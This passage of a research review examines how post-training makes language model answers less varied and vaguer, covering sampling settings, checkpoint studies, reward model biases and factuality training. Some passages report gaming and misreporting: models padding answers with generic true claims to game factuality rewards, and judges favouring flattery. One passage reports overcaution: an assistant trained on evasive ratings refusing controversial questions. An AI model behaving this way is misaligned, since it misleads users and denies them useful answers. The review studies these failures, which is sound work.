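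At most points in a text, only a few words fit. In the story data, under 4% of the vocabulary accounted for 90% of the probability at a typical step, and in the programming data the figure was 0.03%. A higher temperature shifts probability to good words the model rarely picks, but also to thousands of bad ones. The errors accumulate over a long answer. If the chance of an unacceptable token rises from 0.1% to 1% per step, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no such token falls from 82% to 13%.

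Verine and colleagues propose training models for recall first and lowering the temperature afterwards if precision falls. One of their training methods raised the recall of a small story-writing model from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no loss of precision. Recall rose more in a larger model, from 8.1% to 19.0%, but precision fell from 77% to 60%.

Changing the sampling settings also has less effect on models trained as assistants, because they have fewer plausible next tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, using the entropy formula that gives the effective number of distinct answers. The number was typically two to five times lower in assistants than in their base models, and at the start of an answer it could drop from 12 to 1.2. An effective number of 1.2 corresponds to one token having about 95% of the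 probability and one other token having the rest.

Yang and colleagues argue that this makes assistants insensitive to sampling settings. They tested several models on science and mathematics questions, first at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, then at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. The accuracy of the base model Llama 3 70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its assistant version lost less than three percentage points. But the assistant version of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, so the claim does not hold for every assistant. The test measured accuracy, which a model could maintain even if its wording varied widely.

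### The dispute over min-p

Min-p is a sampling method meant to make high temperatures usable. Nguyen and colleagues report that it improves both the quality and diversity of text, especially at temperatures where other methods fail.

*Artificial Hivemind* tests this on 100 open-ended queries from real users, with 50 answers per model to each query, a temperature of 2 and a min-p of 0.1. Near-copies became less common, but 81% of pairs of answers to the same query still had an embedding similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

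As noted earlier, pairs of answers that express different ideas often score above 0.7 too, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of repetition. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that only 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, depending on the method used to tell ideas apart. Pairs of min-p answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the min-p answers still repeated ideas.

*Artificial Hivemind* originally concluded from this that the problem needed solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection is that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, particularly when that method has no demonstrated effect on diversity.

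*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) supports this with a reanalysis of the human ratings that Nguyen's team had collected. The original analysis omitted a third of the scores, those for sampling with temperature alone. With these restored, min-p scored significantly higher in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only 1 after correcting for the number of comparisons. That one measured quality at a temperature of 3, not diversity. Nguyen's team then ran a second study, in which min-p led only under conditions where its own scores were lower than elsewhere.

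The objection is sound, because a test with 53 raters and a strict correction could miss a small benefit. The reanalysis in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* therefore leaves the effect on diversity unproven without ruling it out. But a simpler reason to expect little from min-p is that it only removes words, so it can't widen the choice at any given temperature. Any extra diversity has to come from the higher temperature that min-p makes tolerable.

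The experiment is therefore best read as a test of temperature 2 with a safeguard. It shows that much of the repetition survives under those settings, but it doesn't test other kinds of remedies, such as rewording the prompt. As revised, *Artificial Hivemind* is closer to this position and describes sampling methods as "an important part of the solution" alongside changes to training.

### Why temperature does not restore lost answers

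Raising the temperature would not reverse the narrowing of whole answers that the theory predicts, even if it produced no garbled words, because temperature acts on one word at a time.

Suppose a model starts its interview tip with "Research" 40% of the time and always follows that word with "the company". The other 60% of the time, it starts with "Describe" and continues with one of six specific mistakes, each equally likely. The general tip has a probability of 40%, and each specific tip has a probability of 10%. If training cubes the probability of every whole answer, as in the earlier examples, the general tip's probability rises to 91%.

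A temperature of 3 takes cube roots, so it might seem to be the exact remedy:

| | Before training | After training | After training, at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tip | 40% | 91% | 69% |
| Six specific tips together | 60% | 9% | 31% |

A temperature of 3 falls well short of reversing the training. When the software chooses the first word, the six specific tips are a single option, "Describe", with a combined probability of 9%. The software takes the cube root of that total, but reversing the training would require taking the cube root of each tip's probability and then adding the results. No other temperature would work either. Temperature never changes which word is likelier, so "Describe" can't get past 50%.

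*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that temperature sampling, which works word by word, generally differs from reshaping the probabilities of whole answers. Reshaping whole answers divides by one constant at the end. Temperature sampling divides by a new constant at every step, and that constant depends on the words so far. The two methods match only if the product of those constants is the same for every possible answer, which almost never happens. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the word-by-word method "myopic" for this reason.

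The two methods can have opposite effects. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that sharpening whole answers favours words that lead to a few very likely continuations, while a low temperature favours words that lead to many less likely ones. In the interview example, cubing the probabilities of whole answers raised the general tip from 40% to 91%. Lowering the original model's temperature to one third would instead raise "Describe" from 60% to 77%, making the specific tips more likely too.

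Some newer methods do target whole answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes one that samples word by word and uses weights to correct at each step, so that the results follow the reshaped distribution of complete texts. The method is meant to sharpen that distribution for reasoning problems. Flattening it instead would make rare good answers more likely, but it would do the same for garbled texts, which vastly outnumber good ones.

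## Comparisons of a model before and after each stage of training

Sampling settings can't bring back answers that a model has almost stopped giving, so it matters when in training this happens. Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see after which stage the answers start to converge. These studies measure diversity and provide only indirect evidence about specificity.

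Early results suggested that training on human ratings makes a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that Kirk and colleagues (2023) found this effect when a model trained by reinforcement learning from human ratings wrote summaries, but no meaningful difference when it followed instructions. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) used ten open models to simulate groups of people and asked which colour goes with words such as "chalk". No simulated group varied as much as real people do. Preference-tuned versions were about as varied as their counterparts without that tuning, or less so, except for Gemma models at some temperatures.

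### The Olmo 3 comparison

The most detailed comparison uses Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the checkpoints and the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model.

The reasoning line writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The instruction line answers directly, and its fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, which here rewards answers that a program can check. The reinforcement-only line skips supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

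Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested opinions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, removed any written-out reasoning and measured semantic diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
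|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The temperature of 0.6 explains little of the loss, since lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.6 cut its diversity by only 11%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the reasoning and instruction lines to their data. Two teacher models write in a limited range of ways, and a model that imitates them inherits that range. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the instruction line's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned reasoning model. That model had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the 38-point loss is the net result of a steep fall and a partial recovery.

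The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In the instruction line, direct preference optimisation reduced diversity by 53 points on news summaries but by only 2 points on answers to difficult user requests. It increased diversity by 21 points on grade-school mathematics, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37.

The reinforcement-only models kept their variety partly because they had learned fewer of the skills an assistant needs. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the finished reasoning model, and a judging model rated their stories about as highly as the base model's.

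### What direct preference optimisation does

Direct preference optimisation has no reward model to score the preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs. Instead, it calculates an implied reward from the model's own probabilities:

reward(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the copy saved before this stage. The formula comes from rearranging the exact solution given earlier and dropping a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. An answer's reward is therefore high if training has made it much more likely.

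The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between the two rewards into a predicted chance that a rater picks the preferred answer. Training adjusts the model to raise that chance. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the rejected one's. The gap is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which gives a predicted chance of only 53%, so training continues to widen the gap.

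In the instruction line, this stage had plenty of variety to remove. In the reasoning line, fine-tuning had left little.

### Varied wording, similar content

The wording often became more varied even as the meanings converged. On story writing, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished reasoning model, while the vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The vocabulary score counts distinct words and short phrases across the 16 answers and adjusts for length. A model can raise it by telling the same kind of story in different words each time, because sampling varies the wording even when the content stays the same.

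Part of the rise may reflect a weakness of the base model. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, as GPT-2 did, and repetition within a story also lowers the vocabulary score. At a temperature of 1, the base model scored 0.36. The pattern is not universal, since the reasoning model's vocabulary narrowed on grade-school mathematics and algebra.

Measures of semantic diversity can also miss differences in plot. Karouzos and colleagues used another model to check whether pairs of answers contradicted each other, and on balance the tuned models' stories still contradicted each other. Two stories can therefore have similar themes and styles but different plots.

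The reasoning format might have caused some of the narrowing, so Karouzos and colleagues also made the reasoning models answer without reasoning first. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their scores for summaries contradict this. For summaries of Reddit posts, the finished model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and for one set of news articles it rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The news summaries also got worse, winning 50% of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 98%, so some of the extra variety was probably error. On most other tasks, diversity barely changed.

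### How much of the loss was wrong answers

Variety among wrong answers is not worth keeping, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones, for six tasks with checkable answers. Diversity among the correct answers fell after training, which means the base model's variety had not come only from its mistakes.

When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the loss of variety remained for requests with strict formatting rules, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems, and under 10% for another. In that last set, nearly all of the lost variety had come from wrong programs.

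One way to get a more reliable answer is to sample several and take the most common, but this helps less when a model has lost variety among its correct answers. On grade-school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the finished reasoning model's by only 0.4 points. The reasoning model had less room to improve, since it started at 93%, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical, so the extra ones added little.

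Nobody can sort answers to open questions, such as how to prepare for an interview, into right and wrong this way, so the study can't show how much of the variety lost on those questions consisted of bad answers.

### Better stories of fewer kinds

The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories on average, as measured by the Vendi Score, compared with about 2.6 for the finished reasoning and instruction models. The judging model, GPT-4.1 mini, still chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

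Most of both changes had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the instruction line was down to 3.2 distinct stories and won 93% of comparisons. The later stages brought these figures to 2.6 and 97%.

The win rate doesn't show that narrowing made the stories better. The judge compared the stories in pairs, so it couldn't penalise repetition across the 16. The base model was also easy to beat because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

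### Whether one stage is to blame

No single stage is always the main cause. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the effective number of plausible next tokens when two sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier model family, wrote stories. In the model with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning reduced this number by 42% and direct preference optimisation reduced it by 21%. In the model with 13 billion, the reductions were 15% and 26%. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that the smaller model lost diversity at every stage. It measured diversity by how hard each new answer was for a model to predict when given the others.

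The narrowing may exist before these stages. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They tested this with metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor but included neither the five topics used for testing nor the comparisons the researchers expected. After tuning, one comparison was still clearly the most common for four of the five topics. When the researchers added a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not pick up the comparison and called time a river in 48% of its answers. The model learned an implausible comparison only when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example.

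Another experiment involved no fine-tuning. When asked only to complete a metaphor about time, base models compared it to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, Llama's base model chose a river 87% of the time, while Olmo 3's chose a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3's chose a thief 76% of the time.

A base model can continue a prompt as a forum post, a novel or a school exercise, and some of its variety comes from switching between these. Fine-tuning trains it to respond as an assistant, so Olmo 3 may have lost part of the 62% of its variety because it switches less. The base model's answers may already have varied little when it wrote as an assistant.

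The evidence that fine-tuning cannot introduce new favourites is weaker. Seven copies of an absurd metaphor among a thousand examples were enough to install it, and real fine-tuning data may repeat a pattern far more often. Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned only one base model, on one kind of task.

### The chat template

Assistants receive each message inside a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without the template in five tuned models on nine tasks. Diversity was higher without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Removing the template doubled semantic diversity from 0.19 to 0.38 when Llama 3 8B completed short stories from one collection. When the researchers asked for random news 1,024 times, answers with the template were mostly about science, while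 answers without it also covered sport, health and politics.

The choice of markers mattered little. Answers were still less varied than those to the bare request when the markers were replaced with meaningless ones or with the words "user" and "assistant".

To find out whether the template itself was responsible, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with the template and another copy without it. On the same kind of short story, diversity was as follows:

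| Fine-tuning | Prompt | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| With template | With template | 0.36 |
| Without template | Without template | 0.40 |
| With template | Without template | 0.47 |

On this task, the copy that never saw a template was much closer in variety to the copy in the first row than to the one in the last, so the template alone probably did not cause the narrowing. The larger gain in variety came from prompting a model in a format it had not learned to answer in. This suggests that the template acts as a cue for habits learned in fine-tuning, much like the phrase "Sure! Happy to help." On factual questions, however, the copy that never saw a template gave the most varied answers of the three.

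The small model trained with the template did worse without it. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, and its success at following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%. The copy trained without a template scored 44% and 31%, so a developer might be able to leave the template out from the start. People who use a chat service can't make this choice, because the service adds the template for them.

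### Models that vary too much

The Olmo 3 study uses the base model's variety as the baseline, but a base model can be more varied than anyone needs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people instead, dividing the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as people do, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices as people do.

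The study tested four small models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the study compared answers by structure instead of by exact match, the two Gemma models' answers varied too little and the two Qwen models' answers varied too much.

Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model was within 10% of the human level. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. One Qwen model's ratio started near 1, rose to 2.2 on an American survey, and then fell back towards 1 as the number of examples grew.

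A short proof explains why enough data should work:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

C is the chance that two answers match, and KL measures how badly the model's probabilities fit people's answers. If KL is 0.01, the model's C and people's C can differ by at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning reduces KL, so a model that fits the data closely enough must also give answers about as varied as people's. This guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts and people in the data.

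In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), more fine-tuning data had the opposite effect, and models wrote less varied stories the more standard examples they were trained on. Both results make sense if fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's output towards that of its data. Survey respondents disagree with one another, while standard fine-tuning examples tend to cover a narrower range than the web text a base model learns from. Springer and colleagues tested this directly by fine-tuning models on about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics gave less varied output. This is better evidence for the role of data than the Olmo 3 comparison, because only the range of the stories changed.

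Human data doesn't always help. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), training on material written by teachers generally brought only limited gains in the variety of teaching approaches. Supervised fine-tuning on essay feedback was the exception, but it made the model ask questions more often than the human commenters did. About 41% of the model's comments contained questions, compared with 27% of the human comments it was trained on.

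### Training that keeps more variety

Some remedies change how training treats good but unusual answers. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the loss of diversity to small, curated datasets, which strengthen their dominant patterns in the model and weaken rarer ones, and proposes a different fine-tuning method. For preference tuning, *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes variants that favour diverse answers among the preferred ones or treat two similarly good answers as a tie. Allowing ties addresses the problem described in the theory, where training turns a tiny difference in reward into a near-certain choice.

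Springer and colleagues go further and change how the base model learns. They did this because, in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after fine-tuning the larger models wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones. A larger model can fit the fine-tuning data more closely, including its narrow range of subjects.

Their method separates the choice of subject from the writing:

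1. While the base model is learning from ordinary documents, each passage comes with tags for features such as its topic, location and people. The model learns to write tags as well as text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags. The model learns to write the answer that fits the tags, but training almost never corrects its choice of tags, so that choice stays close to what it learned from the documents.
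3. When a user sends a request, the model first samples some tags and then writes an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

Springer and colleagues trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters this way and scored the variety of their stories on eight features, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. At the largest size, the ordinary base model scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88, while the tagged model scored 8.30, so the method prevented about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same, at 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without.

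Both the tagged documents and the sampled tags were necessary. When the tagged model skipped the tags and answered directly, its score fell to 7.01. A developer therefore can't expect the same benefit from adding the method to an existing base model. The experiments stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the variety would remain after preference tuning.

More varied subjects don't guarantee more specific writing. In one example from Springer and colleagues, the model chose tags for Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, but then opened its story "in a quiet corner of the world".

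## Tests of what human raters and reward models prefer

Training on ratings makes answers vaguer only if raters, or the reward models that learn from them, score vague answers higher. In one direct test, reward models scored the vague answer higher for about 61% of questions, while people chose it much less often. Other studies suggest that people favour familiar text, but that evidence is less direct.

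### Vague and specific versions of one answer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how length, list format, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect an answer's score. They call an answer vague if it touches on many aspects of a topic but gives no concrete information about any of them. A vague answer about the benefits of exercise might mention weight, body composition, health and well-being, while a specific one might explain that exercise reduces deep abdominal fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

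For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o produced each pair of answers in three steps:

1. It answered the question.
2. It rewrote that answer to mention a wider range of aspects without giving detail on any of them.
3. It rewrote the vague version to go deeper into the single most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length.

The test compared the texts from steps 2 and 3. Both are rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting on style or quality should apply to both. Keeping the length similar prevents the reward models from scoring a text higher just because it is longer.

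The four reward models in the test were all trained on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs. On average, they scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is around ten points, so the true rate could be from just above 50% to about 70%.

Three of the researchers judged the same pairs, because the questions needed expert knowledge. Their majority choice was the vague version far less often than the reward models' choice was, and the two choices differed in more than half of the pairs. On a question about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions, the three judges preferred an answer that explained what particular kinds of neural network had contributed. The reward models gave a higher score to a list of eight headings, such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", with a broad remark under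 each.

The human judgments in this comparison are weak evidence. The judges knew what the study was testing, and specialists may want more depth than a newcomer who needs an overview. Even so, all three agreed on only about 57% of the pairs that had a clear majority.

List format may also explain part of the result. In a separate test, the reward models chose a more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and in the example above, the vague answer was a list while the specific one was prose.

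Neither version used facts about the person asking, so the result doesn't show how a reward model would score the pharmacy technician's interview plan against general advice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the preferences of three chat models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people's. The models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

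### Length and lists

People like lists about as much as reward models do. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, when only one answer was a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

Reward models chose the padded version of an answer more often than people did, 60.1% of the time compared with 33.7%. Extra length correlated at 0.67 with the reward models' choices and at −0.09 with people's.

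*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for long answers in the data. It describes two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward models less accurate overall. On questions where people did want the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Length is partly a sign of quality, so a developer can't simply remove it from the score.

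### Correcting the preference for vague answers

The Skywork sample explains the reward models' preference for lists better than their preference for vagueness. Raters chose lists clearly more often and jargon slightly more often (54.4%). The correlation between vagueness and raters' choices was about the same as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' own test, where people chose the vague version far less often than the reward models did. The researchers suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

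To correct the reward models, they took pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague. They then trained the models further on about a thousand of these new pairs, each with the original preferred answer marked as better than the vague one.

After this, the reward models chose the vague version 29.8 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points. When the researchers corrected length, jargon and vagueness together, the share of vague choices fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

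The improvement may be smaller on ordinary answers. The same rewriting instruction produced the vague texts for both training and testing, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. The correction can also go too far, as it did for lists, where reward models already matched people fairly well and disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The study measured the reward models' choices and did not test whether an assistant trained with a corrected reward model gives more specific answers.

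### Human ratings and familiar text

Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matched on prompt and correctness score, and tested whether the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

Familiarity here is the average log probability per token under a base model. The estimated weight on familiarity, the α in the theory of typicality bias, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the positive weights.

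The effect is moderate. By the Llama estimate, an answer that is one standard deviation more familiar than its rival has about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

Two further checks supported the result. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the weight was 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and measured familiarity with five base models. The preferred answer was the more familiar one 54% to 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. The second check is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, and a correct answer may be both more familiar and better. The ratings in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

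These correlations can't prove that raters reward familiarity itself. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and relevance, and a clear answer may also be easier for a base model to predict. Length could also contribute, because the main analysis did not adjust for it. Longer texts often have a higher average probability per token, since the earlier words make the later ones easier to predict. A stronger test would have people compare rewrites that differ only in familiarity, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for vagueness.

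A preference for familiar text also does not imply a preference for vague text. Srinivas and colleagues found that large base models often give a specific but false completion a higher probability than a general but true one.

### Model judges and familiar text

If training makes a model's writing more predictable, the model might also prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with checkpoints from two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each checkpoint wrote very short stories and then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family.

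The writing did become more predictable. When scored by a base model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 models had 7.0% to 9.2% lower surprisal per token, and those from the trained Zephyr models had 24% to 25% lower.

Training hardly changed the models' judgments of which story was better. OLMo-2's base model leaned towards the more predictable story by about 2 percentage points in an average pair, and Zephyr's base model leaned slightly the other way. Training did not increase any judge's preference for predictable stories by as much as one point, although ten prompts are too few to rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points in an average pair.

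Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. It also made them unreliable when asked which story was "more creative". Given a story and the same words in scrambled order, one Zephyr checkpoint chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

This finding is a reason not to assume that every model judge rewards familiar text. It does not contradict the HelpSteer result, which concerned people's ratings, mostly of a different kind of text. Preference tuning acts directly on what a model writes, so biased human ratings could make its writing more predictable without changing how it judges text.

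Reward models may also favour text that resembles AI assistants' answers, whether or not people find that text more natural. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how much more likely a text is under one language model than under a panel of others, and checks whether reward rises with that difference. The results suggest that reward models favour the styles of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, whose answers are common in public preference data.

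### When people's tastes differ

Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per answer, which makes it hard to tell a mediocre answer from one that some people love and others hate. *Artificial Hivemind* addresses this by having 25 people rate each answer or pair of answers. The answers are to 50 queries from Infinity-Chat, the paper's collection of open-ended questions from real users. The 31,250 ratings consist of 18,750 scores from 1 to 5 for single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers.

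The study compared average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four model judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score reflected how predictable an answer was to that model. All three kinds of score correlated less with human ratings among answers of similar quality and among answers on which people disagreed.

Part of this drop is a statistical effect. If every answer in a group has an average rating between 3.4 and 3.6, even a good reward model's small errors are enough to scramble their order. The groups with the most disagreement among the single-answer scores also contained only 15 to 120 of the 750 answers. The study therefore doesn't establish that reward models handle differences in taste any worse than they handle other close calls.

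The problem still matters, because training can magnify even a small gap in reward between two answers that people like equally.

*Beyond Correctness* tested whether models could pick the text people preferred from 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for correctness and length. Ordinary reward models did little better than chance, picking the preferred text 52.7% of the time, and language models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict reached 81.8%, so people's preferences in these pairs were far from random.

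Ratings may be more informative when the rater is also the person asking. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, people talk to two unnamed models about a subject that matters to them, then compare them. By June 2026, the study had covered 51 models and more than 100,000 comparisons. People rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but a model trained on the pooled ratings would still learn to flatter. Attempts to predict people's choices levelled off at 66% accuracy. Demographic differences explained only about 1% of how people judged, so knowing a user's age or nationality would be a poor substitute for knowing what that user needs.

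### Evasive replies

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reported that crowdworkers on an earlier Anthropic project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to engage with controversial questions.

This preference does not seem to extend to every kind of request. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusals did little to separate chosen from rejected replies in HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices between assistant replies. An average across many kinds of request could still hide a preference for refusals in the harmful cases. Refusing is also different from hedging, as when an assistant answers the interview question with "it depends on the role" and so commits itself to very little.

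### Penalties for factual errors

Developers can also make answers vaguer by penalising mistakes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for factual precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that an automatic checker finds correct. The model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. It is easier to get a perfect score with one safe claim than with fifty claims, at least one of which will probably be wrong.

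Also rewarding the number of correct claims created a new problem, because the model could add facts that were correct but generic. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law that would have suited a question about almost any immigration lawyer.

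The final reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and overall quality count. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, all correct, and another makes fifty, of which 45 are correct. On the first part of the reward, the short answer scores higher, with 0.91 against 0.88. When the second part is added with λ at 0.1, the detailed answer scores higher, with 1.27 against 1.15.

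With this reward, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and answers contained 23% more correct claims. A penalty for errors doesn't have to reduce detail if the reward also increases with detail and relevance.

A model can also lower its error rate by adding claims that are true but nearly useless. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that this can happen when the penalty is the number of false claims divided by the total number of claims. An answer with two errors in ten claims has an error rate of 20%. Adding ten true statements such as "a doctor can advise on treatment" would lower the rate to 10% without correcting either error. The developers weight the claims and adjust the strength of the penalty according to how well the answer performs the medical task.

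Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. An answer scores 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction with web documents, and 0 otherwise. This reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a reward based on the share of correct claims.

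The all-or-nothing reward surprisingly preserved detail, even though each extra claim is another chance to score 0. If each claim is 98% likely to be correct and errors are independent, an answer with fifty claims has a 36% chance of being error-free. Other parts of the training probably helped. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour and stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

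The same training made the model say "I don't know" more often on short factual questions when the prompt allowed it. Wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA, a test of often obscure facts. When the prompt asked for a best guess instead, the model was about as accurate as before, so it had lost little knowledge.

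## Measurements of how alike answers are across models and users

Different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions, and the available evidence suggests that their answers are more alike than those of different people. However, the best-known measurements overstate the similarity. People who take their ideas from an assistant also tend to produce similar work. These findings are about how much answers differ from each other, so they don't show that any single answer is vague.

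### Fifty answers from each model

*Artificial Hivemind* took its questions from WildChat. The researchers started with 37,426 short English messages to GPT-4, and GPT-4o picked out 26,070 that could have many reasonable answers. About 58% of these asked for creative content, and 15% asked for ideas.

For the main comparison, the researchers chose 100 of these questions and sampled 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For each model and question, they averaged the embedding similarity over every pair of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in about 44%.

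Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success, which is less surprising because both models come from the same company.

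The researchers also counted how many models had written the 50 most similar answers to each question. On average, those answers came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would have come from one model.

The paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. The original version of the paper reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one about a river and the other about a weaver.

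### How similar different ideas look

A main objection in Schaeffer and colleagues' September 2026 reanalysis is that a similarity score means little without a suitable comparison.

*Artificial Hivemind* compared its similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated questions. That is a low baseline, because any two answers on the same topic score much higher.

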